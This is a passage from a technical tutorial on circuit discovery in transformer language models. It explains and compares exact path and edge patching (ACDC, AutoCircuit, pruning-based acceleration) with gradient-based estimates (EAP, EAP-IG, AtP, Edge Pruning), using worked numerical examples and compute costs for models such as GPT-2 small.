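These figures measure how much of the reference circuit the search found, but not how much it included from outside that circuit. Lowering the threshold increases both. The low figure for edges is also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues patched many heads in groups, so some of the individual edges in the reference may have little effect. Still, the figure suggests that finding the right heads is much easier than finding how they are connected. On a benchmark, the method did well for GPT-2 small but poorly for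 Qwen2.5, which has more layers. Brunello and colleagues think it found too few edges in Qwen2.5.

### What pruning can miss

Dropping a weak partial path is safe only if none of its extensions is stronger. Brunello and colleagues assume that none is, because longer paths tend to have smaller effects. But a partial path that starts at a head carries the whole change in that head's output, which combines everything the head received. If the components responded linearly, the partial path's effect would be the sum of its extensions' effects, so large effects with opposite signs could cancel and make the partial path look weak.

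Suppose one signal raises the logit difference by 0.5 through a head, while another lowers it by 0.5 through the same head. The head's edge to the logits then has no net effect, so the search drops it and never finds either path. Opposing signals occur in the indirect-object circuit, where the duplicate-token heads have opposite effects through the keys and values of the steering heads.

Many small effects can disappear in the same way. If 10,000 paths each had an effect of 0.00009 and the effects were additive, their total would be 0.9, but each path would still fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't reveal redundant paths, because patching them one at a time has no effect.

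*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports strong cancellation between paths in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was often active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The neuron was connected to that score by 16,384 paths, many of them strong, whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. A search that filtered neurons by their net effect would have discarded all of these paths.

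To measure a path, they move gradually from a baseline input to the actual one instead of switching in a single step. At each step they multiply the derivatives along the path, then add up the results to get the path's contribution. The contributions of all the paths always sum to the total change in the output. In the two-component network, the contributions are 6, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 12. Patching the same four paths one at a time gives changes of 8, 5, 2 and 1, for a total of 16. The totals differ because patching counts the interaction between the two paths through $f_1$ twice, while the gradual method splits it equally between them.

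Their search also avoids the unsafe assumption. It builds paths from the input and calculates an upper limit on how much any completion of each partial path could contribute. To set these limits, it first calculates the largest product of derivatives, ignoring signs, that any route from each neuron to the output could have. Because the limit is based on the strongest single route rather than the net effect of all routes, the search doesn't miss paths whose effects cancel out. It always extends the partial path with the highest limit, so when a complete path ranks highest, no unexplored path can contribute more.

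On a laptop, this method found the strongest paths in a 12-layer network that has about $10^{28}$ paths. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested, although Liu and colleagues can't guarantee that for every network. They tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina. They also measured how pairs of attention heads interact in an image-recognising transformer, but the search itself runs over single neurons. Ranking paths between the heads of a language model would require a similar limit for components that exchange whole vectors.

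## What exact patching costs and how to search with it

Without an upper limit of that kind, an exact search of a language model has to test edges instead of whole paths. A search is exact if it measures each effect by running the model with the signal actually replaced. The compute required is roughly the number of edges times the compute needed to test one, and researchers have found ways to reduce both factors.

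### Counting edges and paths

GPT-2 small has 157 senders: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. With layers numbered from zero, the heads in layer $\ell$ can read the embedding and the 13 components of each earlier layer, or $1+13\ell$ senders. Each layer has 36 head inputs (a query, key and value for each of 12 heads), so the number of edges into heads is

$$36\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(1+13\ell)=36\times 870=31{,}320.$$

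An MLP layer also takes input from the 12 heads in its own layer, which gives it $13(\ell+1)$ senders. That adds 1,014 edges over the 12 layers. The final residual stream takes input from all 157 senders, which adds 157 edges and brings the total to 32,491.

Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges. The extra 432 are exactly three per head, so they are probably links inside the heads. Miller and colleagues mention that the older code counts some bookkeeping edges that their library, AutoCircuit, leaves out, although the underlying graphs are the same.

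For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $G$ sets of keys and values per layer, the same reasoning gives

$$E=(H+2G)\Big[L+\tfrac{(H+1)L(L-1)}{2}\Big]+\tfrac{(H+1)L(L+1)}{2}+L(H+1)+1.$$

In GPT-2, $G=H$, and the largest part of the formula is about $\tfrac32(HL)^2$, or 1.5 times the square of the number of heads. The number of edges therefore grows with the square of the number of components. Doubling GPT-2 small from 12 layers to 24 would give it 134,245 edges, slightly more than four times as many.

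| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Key-value sets per layer | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 12 | 32,491 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 20 | 20 | 810,703 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 25 | 2,235,025 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 16 | 8 | 635,977 |

*IBCircuit* (2026) gives the same total for GPT-2 XL. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from 2025, has about 15 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large but fewer edges, partly because its heads share keys and values. If each head had its own, the model would have 943,561 edges.

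GPT-2 small has far too many paths to test individually. At each of its 12 layers, a path can skip the attention heads or enter one of 12 heads through one of three inputs, which makes 37 options. It can then pass through the MLP layer or skip it, which doubles the total to 74. This gives $74^{12}$ paths from input to output, or about $2.7\times10^{22}$, even without counting separate paths for each token position. At a billion paths per second, testing them all would take more than 800,000 years.

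Some claims about sets of paths still take little compute to test. *How To Do Patching Fast* explains that edge patching is enough whenever every copy of a component in the tree receives the same input. Edge patching can't test a claim that one path runs from head 0.0 through an MLP layer to head 1.0, and another from head 0.1 through the same MLP layer to head 1.1, with the cross-connections excluded. That test would require giving the MLP layer two different inputs in the same run.

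### What one sweep costs

In Wang and colleagues' four-pass procedure, passes A and B run once per batch of prompts, while C and D run again for every sender. Testing all 144 heads against one receiver therefore takes $2+2\times144=290$ forward passes. Many of these are unnecessary:

- With the final residual stream as the receiver, pass C already gives the logits, so 146 passes are enough.
- With the query of head 9.9 as the receiver, only the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8 can have an effect, which leaves 218 passes.
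- If each MLP layer is a node, pass C becomes a subtraction and an addition, so the query of 9.9 needs only 110 passes. For the final stream, the two ordinary runs then provide everything except the last layer norm and the unembedding.

The remaining passes don't have to cover the whole model either. For the query of 9.9 with the MLP layers recomputed, pass C freezes the other heads, so it only has to run the MLP layers between the sender and layer 9, five on average. Pass D can start from stored values at layer 9 and run the last three layers. An MLP layer contains about two thirds of a full layer's weights, so passes C and D together take about half the computation of a full pass for each sender. This reduces the sweep from 218 passes to the equivalent of about 59.

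Since this receiver is at the last token, the altered signals never reach any other position. Storing the keys and values for the first 13 tokens and recomputing only the fourteenth reduces the arithmetic to about that of six full passes. Running time falls by less because a GPU handles many small jobs inefficiently, but running several senders in one batch recovers some of the lost speed.

The indirect-object trace used about eight sweeps, including those that found nothing. Even without shortcuts, these sweeps would take only 2,320 passes per batch, compared with 32,491 if each edge had its own pass. The trace needs so few passes because a person decides after each sweep which few inputs to test next.

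### How ACDC deletes edges

Conmy and colleagues replaced that person with a fixed rule. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and removes whatever it can:

1. Choose the graph, a set of prompt pairs and a threshold $\tau$. Store every component's output on the counterfactual prompts.
2. Start at the model's output and go through its incoming edges one at a time, from the latest senders to the earliest.
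3. Replace the signal on the edge with its counterfactual value, while keeping the replacements on all the edges deleted so far. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from those of the full model.
4. Delete the edge permanently if this distance has risen by less than $\tau$. Otherwise, restore the edge.
5. Move back to the next component and do the same with its incoming edges, until none are left.

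The distance is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, averaged over the prompts. With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the current circuit and $t$ for a token,

$$D(G\,\|\,H)=\sum_t p_G(t)\log\frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)},$$

and ACDC deletes edge $e$ if $D(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$.

The two-component network from earlier is small enough to follow by hand. It has $f_0(x)=2x$, $f_1(A)=A^2$ with $A=f_0+x$, and an output of 12 on the original input 1. The counterfactual input is 0. With the distance from 12 in place of the KL divergence, and a threshold of 2.5, ACDC proceeds like this:

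| Edge tested | Output without it | Distance from 12 | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1\to Y$ | 3 | 9 | 9 | Keep |
| $f_0\to Y$ | 10 | 2 | 2 | Delete |
| $x\to Y$ | 9 | 3 | 1 | Delete |
| $f_0\to f_1$ | 1 | 11 | 8 | Keep |
| $x\to f_1$ | 4 | 8 | 5 | Keep |
| $x\to f_0$ | 1 | 11 | 8 | Keep |

The third test starts from a distance of 2 because $f_0\to Y$ has already been deleted. The finished circuit has four edges and an output of 9. Its distance from the full model is 3, which exceeds the threshold because the threshold limits the effect of each deletion but not their total effect. In a model with 32,000 edges, many deletions that each seem harmless can together produce a poor circuit, so the final divergence needs to be checked separately.

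A threshold of 1.5 would also keep $f_0\to Y$. With a threshold of 5.5, ACDC deletes $x\to f_1$, which has a rise of 5, and then $x\to f_0$, whose rise has fallen to 4. The two remaining edges have no connection to the input, and the output is 0. The second edge looked less important because deleting the first had removed the part of the square that needed both signals.

The order in which ACDC tests edges matters most when either of two signals is enough to produce the output. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer whose MLP layer computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of two heads, both equal to 1. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) Setting $a$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Setting $b$ to 0 as well changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps the second edge. The circuit therefore always contains just one of the two heads,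 whichever ACDC tests second. ACDC could drop a backup head from a circuit in the same way.

### How much the settings matter

The best-known result is the 68-edge greater-than circuit, found using a threshold of 0.01585 and the change in the probability of valid years instead of the KL divergence. It includes all five types of component in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had traced by hand. But their circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encode it, so the search recovered only about a quarter of them.

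They also compared ACDC's circuits with hand-made ones over a range of thresholds. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the search ranks every edge in the hand-made circuit above all other edges, and about 0.5 if it ranks edges at random. In the docstring task, a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Task | KL divergence, counterfactual values | Task's own measure, counterfactual values | KL divergence, zeros |
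|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

On the greater-than task, the measure that produced the 68 edges does no better than chance when scored across all thresholds. Pessimistic interpolation between the points lowers this score, but it still shows how much the 68-edge result depends on one well-chosen threshold.

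The replacement values matter as much. On two toy transformers compiled from short programs, ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200 with counterfactual values and a perfect 1.000 on both with zeros, whereas counterfactual values did better on the language tasks. Miller and colleagues later attributed the toy-model result to reference circuits that were correct only when the replacement values were zeros.

The hand-made circuits are imperfect references too. The circuit for the indirect-object task has 1,041 edges because Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next.

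In the docstring model, which has 1,377 edges, a threshold of 0.095 gave a circuit of 34 edges that closely resembled the hand-made one. The 34-edge circuit had an average logit difference of −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it favoured a wrong variable. The hand-made circuit did almost as badly, at −1.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 kept 258 edges and raised the logit difference to 0.58. The circuit that best matches a human explanation can therefore be too small to do the task.

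On the indirect-object task, one run with a threshold of 0.0575 found nine heads, all of which belong to the known circuit. It missed the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 recovered them in a circuit of 443 edges, along with several heads that don't appear in the original study. A search that maximises the logit difference doesn't find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing them increases that difference. KL divergence avoids this by counting any change in the predictions as damage, and Conmy and colleagues recommend it as the least flawed measure they tried.

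The order of testing also affected results outside the toy example. On induction in a two-layer model, testing the heads within each layer in ascending order gave better circuits than the usual descending order. Anyone using ACDC should run it with several thresholds and at least two orders, and distrust edges that appear in only one of the resulting circuits.

### Making each test cheaper

ACDC needs one new forward pass for each edge it tests, since it has already computed the divergence of the current circuit. It can skip the incoming edges of any component that has lost all its outgoing edges. The search takes longer at low thresholds because more components remain, and their incoming edges must be tested.

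The nine-head run took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. It used 50 prompts and a simpler graph that gives each head a single input, leaving 11,611 edges. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports about five hours on an A100 for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, or 0.02 seconds for each of its 810,703 edges. At that rate, Gemma 3 12B would take about four hours per prompt. The actual time would probably be much longer, because each pass through Gemma requires more computation.

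Part of the cost comes from the software. The original ACDC code attaches a separate function to the model for each edge, so it slows down as the number of edges in the circuit grows. AutoCircuit handles all the edges together. It stores every sender's counterfactual output in one large array. During the patched run, it records each sender's current output in a second array, and changes the input of each receiver $w$ to

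$$r_w+\sum_u m_{uw}\big(u(x')-u_{\text{now}}\big),$$

where $r_w$ is the stream that $w$ would otherwise read, $u_{\text{now}}$ is what sender $u$ has produced in this run, and $m_{uw}$ is 1 for a patched edge and 0 for an intact one. A GPU can compute the whole sum in one operation, so patching 30,000 edges takes about as long as patching one.

One drawback is the memory needed to store the two arrays. For GPT-2 small, they take up about 13.5 megabytes for each 14-token prompt in 32-bit arithmetic, and they grow with the number of senders. The method also requires every MLP layer to be a node, so it can't reproduce Wang and colleagues' version of path patching.

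AutoCircuit also avoids repeating work in early layers. ACDC moves backwards from the output, so when it tests an edge into layer 9, it hasn't yet deleted anything in layers 0 to 8, and their stored outputs are still correct. Because late layers have the most incoming edges, testing an edge into a head of GPT-2 small reruns only 4.4 of the 12 layers on average.

Miller and colleagues timed both programs on a two-layer model with half a million parameters. AutoCircuit was much faster, and its running time didn't depend on how many edges the circuit kept. They plot the times but don't give a single speed-up factor. The stored layers account for some of the difference, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the new patching method. *How To Do Patching Fast* predicts a similar ratio on larger models, but the old code was too slow to check this thoroughly on GPT-2.

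Lowering numerical precision also saves time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, first ran ACDC with 8-bit numbers throughout. On the indirect-object task, the area under the curve fell from 0.98 to 0.53, close to chance, because rounding erased the small differences that the search has to detect. They then kept the sending head at 32 bits, the other heads at 8 bits and the rest of the model at 16. This brought the area back up to 0.96 and cut a run on GPT-2 from 99 minutes to 21. Much of the gain comes from loading the next head's precise weights while the GPU is still computing. Without that overlap, the run took 94 minutes. The loss in accuracy was larger on the docstring task, where the area fell from 0.95 to 0.89.

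### Pruning heads before the search

Another option is to test fewer components. Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) removes unpromising heads with a pruning method that takes little compute, then runs path patching only on the remaining heads.

They start with FLAP, a method for shrinking language models that scores each head by its weights and activations in a few forward passes. FLAP often discards heads that matter only for a particular task. They therefore added a second version, which scores a weight $W_{ij}$ by

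$$|W_{ij}|\;\lVert X_{\text{original}}-X_{\text{counterfactual}}\rVert_2,$$

where $X$ is the input that the weight acts on. Heads that receive different inputs on the two kinds of prompt score highly. This version can miss a previous-token head, which behaves much the same on every prompt but may still be essential, so they keep any head that either version selects.

An automated version of the backward trace then runs on these heads and follows any whose effect stands out by a chosen number of standard deviations.

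Andersen and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, on five tasks. They report that pruning reduces the search space by 56% on average, but based on their table of circuit sizes, 56% appears to be the minimum and the average about 65%. Compared with path patching on all heads, the method reduced computation by between 59.63% and 93.27%, and running times followed a similar pattern. The reduction in computation can exceed the share of heads removed because each sweep tests fewer senders, and the search usually finds fewer receivers and so needs fewer sweeps.

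What pruning loses is any head that it wrongly discards, since path patching never gets to test it. On average, the accelerated search found about 64% of the heads that the full search found. The loss varied widely:

| Model and task | Heads, full search | Heads, accelerated | Full-search heads recovered | Logit difference restored, full / accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 21 | 19 | 86% | 97% / 82% |
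| GPT-2 Large, indirect object | 193 | 92 | 48% | 93% / 68% |
| GPT-2 Large, gendered pronouns | 73 | 23 | 34% | 74% / 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object | 121 | 137 | 74% | 61% / 62% |

The full search isn't a reliable standard either. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its circuits ranged from 13 to 115 heads depending on the thresholds. In the third row of the table, the smaller circuit restored more of the logit difference even though it lacked two thirds of the reference heads. So a low recovery rate doesn't always mean a worse circuit, but in the second row the drop from 93% to 68% suggests that pruning removed necessary heads.

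The method also leaves out MLP layers, so it isn't suitable for fully explaining tasks like greater-than. It makes most sense for a first look at a large model. Confirming that a particular head plays no part requires testing that head directly.

### Testing edges in batches

Exact patching was still in use in 2026, mostly in studies of attention heads such as Oh and Demberg's. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead searches over edges, using a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose which edges of GPT-2 small to delete. The network can delete 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once, or all the remaining outgoing edges of one component. After each deletion, one forward pass with all the deleted edges patched measures how closely the circuit still matches the full model.

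Testing a batch of 30 edges therefore takes one pass instead of 30. The risk is that a bad batch shows only that at least one of its edges mattered, and this search can't restore deleted edges. To reduce the risk, the network chooses the edges in a batch one by one and updates its scores after each choice, so it can learn not to delete two edges that substitute for each other.

Khadka trained the network on twelve variants of three tasks, including indirect objects and greater-than, and then applied it to seven new tasks. On gendered pronouns, it found a circuit of 628 edges that scored 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model and 0 is the result of cutting every edge. On a simple syllogism, its circuit had 1,175 edges and scored 0.826. Brief further training reduced that circuit to 290 edges and raised its score to 0.920. The circuits contained most of the heads that earlier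 studies had identified. But Khadka concedes that the method doesn't yet match a separate search for each task on circuit size or compute.

This search considers only the 3,000 edges that a gradient-based estimate ranks highest, so it isn't fully exact. If the estimate misses an important edge, patching afterwards won't find it. Gradient-based estimates are useful because they are fast. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy estimate the effect of every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Query Circuits* reports that gradient methods needed less than 10 seconds for the GPT-2 Large prompt that took ACDC five hours.

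## Estimating the effect of every edge with gradients

Patching an edge adds a known vector to the receiver's input, the sender's counterfactual output minus its original output. If the metric were linear in that input, its gradient would be enough to predict the effect without running the patched model. Backpropagation computes such gradients for the whole model in a single backward pass. Syed and colleagues built edge attribution patching (EAP) on this idea.

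### One backward pass for all edges

Let $M$ be the metric, for example the logit difference, and let $r_w$ be what receiver $w$ reads on the original prompt. With $\delta_u=u(x')-u(x)$ for the change in the output of sender $u$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$M(r_w+\delta_u)-M(r_w)\;\approx\;\delta_u^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial r_w}.$$

The left side is the exact effect of patching the edge, and the right side is its EAP score. If $M$ is the logit difference, a negative score means the edge helps the model produce the right answer.

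The gradient at a receiver is the same for every sender, because the residual stream is a sum and a small change to it has the same effect on $w$ whichever component makes the change. One forward pass on the counterfactual prompt gives every $u(x')$, one on the original gives every $u(x)$, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every receiver. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receivers (432 head inputs, 12 MLP inputs and the final stream), so multiplying the table of changes by the table of gradients gives 69,865 numbers at once. The edge scores are the 32,491 of these that pair a sender with a receiver that can read its output.

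In the small network from earlier, with an original input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0, the score is exact for one edge and overestimates the size of the effect for another. The edge $f_0\to Y$ scores −2, which is exact because the output adds that signal directly. The edge $f_0\to f_1$ carries the same change of −2, but $f_1$ squares its input, and the slope of $A^2$ at $A=3$ is 6, so the edge scores −12. The exact effect is only −8 because the slope falls as $A$ decreases.

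To find a circuit, Syed and colleagues took the absolute value of each edge's score on each pair of prompts, averaged these values over the pairs, and kept the edges with the highest averages. Taking absolute values before averaging keeps an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others, but it also prevents random errors from cancelling.

EAP scores only roughly approximated the exact effects. On the docstring task, the $R^2$ between them was 0.27, and EAP overestimated effects by a factor of about two. The worst overestimates that Syed and colleagues examined came from edges out of the embedding. They suspect this is because a blend of two tokens' embeddings is an unusual input, which makes the metric curve sharply between the two prompts.

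EAP also can't use the KL divergence from the full model's predictions as its metric. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

### A good estimate and a very bad one

Suppose a later head divides its attention between "Mary" and one other position, and adds $4a$ to the logit difference, where $a$ is its attention weight on "Mary". If $s$ is the score for "Mary" minus the score for the other position, then $a=1/(1+e^{-s})$. An earlier head feeds this head's query, and patching the edge between them lowers $s$. The slope of the logit difference with respect to $s$ is $4a(1-a)$.

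In the first case, patching lowers $s$ from 0.5 to 0.1. The weight falls from 0.62 to 0.52, and the logit difference falls by 0.39. The slope at 0.5 is 0.94, which gives an estimate of $0.94\times(-0.4)=-0.38$.

In the second case, patching lowers $s$ from 8 to −2. The weight drops from 0.9997 to 0.12, and the logit difference falls by 3.52. But at $s=8$ the softmax is saturated, so a small change in the score barely moves the weight. The slope is 0.0013 and the estimate is −0.013, so EAP would rank this edge below the first one even though its actual effect is nine times as large.

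An edge that fully determines where a head attends is often important, so this error can remove the edges a researcher is looking for.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

The weight changes between $s=8$ and $s=-2$, so its slope must be large somewhere in between. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The idea comes from integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each part of an input matters, and the combination is called EAP-IG.

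Let $z$ and $z'$ be the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts. The score of an edge is

$$\delta_u^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial r_w}\bigg|_{\,z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')}.$$

Each of the $m$ runs feeds the model a blend of the two prompts' embeddings. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$, so the method needs five backward passes instead of one. In their tests on three tasks, $m=2$ gave an unfaithful circuit for the greater-than task, but values of three or more worked about equally well.

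*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) places the points in the middle of the intervals, at $(k-0.5)/m$ instead of $k/m$. The error in the average then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, at no extra cost. The next table applies these methods to the two invented cases, assuming that $s$ moves in a straight line between the prompts and that nothing else changes:

| Method | First case | Saturated case |
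|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.39 | −3.52 |
| Gradient on the original prompt (EAP) | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| Average of the gradients on the two prompts | −0.39 | −2.11 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | −0.39 | −3.00 |
| EAP-IG, five steps at the midpoints | −0.39 | −3.57 |

EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because a blended prompt gives different predictions from the original and so has a nonzero slope.

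The improvement was largest on subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer, which the model needs, and had selected many heads with no incoming edges. When Hanna and colleagues removed these disconnected parts, the 100- and 200-edge circuits were empty. EAP-IG gave the missing edge a high score. It also did at least as well as EAP on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B wherever the two methods differed noticeably.

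The method of choosing edges from the scores also matters. Hanna and colleagues start with the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge whose receiver is already in the circuit. This gives every component in the circuit a route to the output, which simply taking the top-scoring edges doesn't guarantee.

EAP-IG approximates exact patching better than EAP by some measures but not others. On all six tasks, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from exact patching, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of edges agreed better with the exact ranking only among roughly the top 50.

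The small network suggests one reason. With many steps, EAP-IG scores $f_0\to f_1$ at −6 and $x\to f_1$ at −3, but their exact effects are −8 and −5. Like the gradual method that Liu and colleagues use for paths, EAP-IG divides a joint effect among the edges instead of measuring each edge in an otherwise intact model.

EAP-IG can find a redundant pair of edges that single-edge patching misses. In the toy transformer that Conmy and colleagues built, either of two heads is enough to produce the output, so patching one edge alone has no effect, and the plain gradient is also zero. But when both heads' outputs shrink together, the output starts to fall halfway between the prompts, and EAP-IG with many steps gives each edge a score of −0.5.

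### Variants of the average

One variant blends the output of the sender instead of the whole prompt. It needs separate runs for each group of senders that the model computes in parallel. GPT-2 small has 25 such groups, so five steps take 125 runs. Hanna and colleagues found that this variant worked about as well as their own method, EAP-IG. A version in the AutoCircuit library is faster because it blends all the senders' outputs in the same run, but it did worse than EAP-IG on every task except the indirect-object task.

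The variant that takes the least compute averages the gradients on the two unblended prompts. It needs only one more backward pass than EAP, and EAP-IG beat it on just one of the six tasks, subject–verb agreement. It probably offers the best balance of performance and compute for a first look at a large model.

The direction of patching also affects the estimate. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) studied how GPT-2 medium chooses a continuation that fits a connective such as "so" or "but". It patched original signals into the counterfactual run, so it took the gradient on the counterfactual prompt. In its experiments, EAP was about 1,000 times as fast as exact patching, and about 200 edges recovered roughly 90% of the full model's performance. In the saturated example above, this direction gives an estimate of +4.20 for a true effect of +3.52, because the softmax isn't saturated at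 $s=-2$. If the softmax were saturated on the counterfactual prompt instead, the opposite direction would give the better estimate.

EAP-IG remained in regular use in 2026. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to decide which parts of a model to edit when changing a fact, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to find what makes models overstate their confidence in their answers. Both cite saturation as the reason for not using EAP, and both write the EAP score as the signal multiplied by its gradient, without subtracting the counterfactual signal. Apart from its sign, that formula estimates the effect of setting the signal to zero, which can rank edges differently. Before comparing scores from two papers, it helps to check whether each one subtracted the counterfactual signal.

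### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

*AtP* corrects saturation more directly, by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the score becomes

$$\sum_j\big(\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}},$$

where $\tilde A_{ij}$ is the attention weight with the patched query. In the saturated example the result is exactly −3.52, since the logit difference is linear in the weight.

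When whole queries and keys are the nodes, correcting all of them takes less computation than two forward passes. Correcting edges takes more computation, because each sender changes a query differently and the softmax has to be recomputed for every sender that feeds the query. One can reduce this computation by correcting only the edges into heads whose attention differs substantially between the two prompts. In Pythia-12B, many of the important nodes that the plain gradient missed were queries and keys of this kind.

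Gradients also fail when two routes nearly cancel. Suppose patching an edge lowers the logit difference by 1.0 through the receiver's direct effect on the output, while a later head offsets 0.9 of that drop. The true effect is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the offset by 10%, the estimate is $-1.0+0.99=-0.01$, a tenth of the true effect. Scoring edges individually removes some of this cancellation, because a sender's edge to the logits and its edge to a later head get different scores. But the receiver's own output can still follow routes with opposite effects, as when a name mover raises the logit of "Mary" and also triggers the negative name movers.

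The remedy in *AtP*, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer while blocking the gradient through that layer. With $L$ layers and $S_\ell$ for the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the new score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|S_\ell|.$$

In the invented example with 12 layers, blocking the layer with the offsetting head gives 1.0, blocking the receiver's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten layers gives 0.01. The total is 1.1, and dividing by 11 gives 0.1. This matches the true size exactly only by coincidence, but the edge is no longer near the bottom of the list.

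GradDrop needs as many extra backward passes as the model has layers, or about half that if the experimenter reuses intermediate results. *AtP* recommends it mainly for single prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and averaging over many prompts already reduces it. These recommendations come from tests on nodes. The same reasoning applies to edges, but the size of the benefit may differ.

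### Learning which edges to keep

All the scores so far rate edges one by one, although whether an edge matters can depend on which other edges remain. Edge Pruning instead searches for a set of edges that works together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge an adjustable number $z_{uw}$ between 0 and 1, and each receiver reads

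$$r_w=\sum_u\big(z_{uw}\,u_{\text{now}}+(1-z_{uw})\,u(x')\big),$$

where $u_{\text{now}}$ is what the sender produces in the current run. An edge with $z_{uw}=1$ is intact, and one with $z_{uw}=0$ is fully patched.

Gradient descent adjusts the $z$ values while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions plus a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a chosen size. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of numbers that can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once, because it was hard to get small circuits by training edge masks alone. Throughout training, the gradient for an edge reflects the current state of the other edges. If either of two edges is enough, training can remove one, and the gradient will then favour keeping the other. After training, the method rounds every $z$ to 0 or 1.

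They compared the methods on indirect-object sentences from 30 templates, with circuits that kept about 3.4% of the edges of GPT-2 small. All runs used one H100 GPU:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

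Adding prompts did not improve EAP's results, which suggests that the error came from the straight-line estimate or from scoring each edge separately, rather than from a small sample. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grew as prompts were added because the number of training steps was fixed. The comparison doesn't include EAP-IG, so it probably overstates Edge Pruning's advantage over gradient scores in general.

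The largest model they searched was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87.25% correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model. With only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82%. Although the accuracies were similar, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 9–10% of the questions. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

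Training can also produce different circuits. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points, the circuits were almost equally small and accurate. But the edges that two circuits shared typically made up only 50–70% of all the edges found in either. For circuits of equal size, this means a fifth to a third of each circuit's edges were missing from the other. So an edge's absence from one learned circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, and finding the edges that appear every time takes several runs.

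### Newer scores

Relevance-based scores keep the single backward pass but change how it treats nonlinear functions. A typical relevance rule multiplies by the ratio $f(z)/z$, whereas backpropagation multiplies by the slope $f'(z)$. For $\tanh$ at $z=5$, the slope is about 0.0002 and the ratio is 0.2, so a saturated unit still passes back a useful signal under the relevance rule. When $f(0)=0$, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. It therefore suits comparisons with zero better than comparisons with a counterfactual prompt, and high relevance does not guarantee a large patching effect.

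Another weakness of EAP and its relatives is that their scores depend on the counterfactual prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid this dependence with Spectral Circuit Analysis. They write 100 prompts for each task and five paraphrases of each prompt. They compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights and average it over the paraphrases. They then use singular value decomposition to find the few directions common to the gradients of each attention or MLP layer. A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer are consistent with one another and the head accounts for a large share of the common directions.

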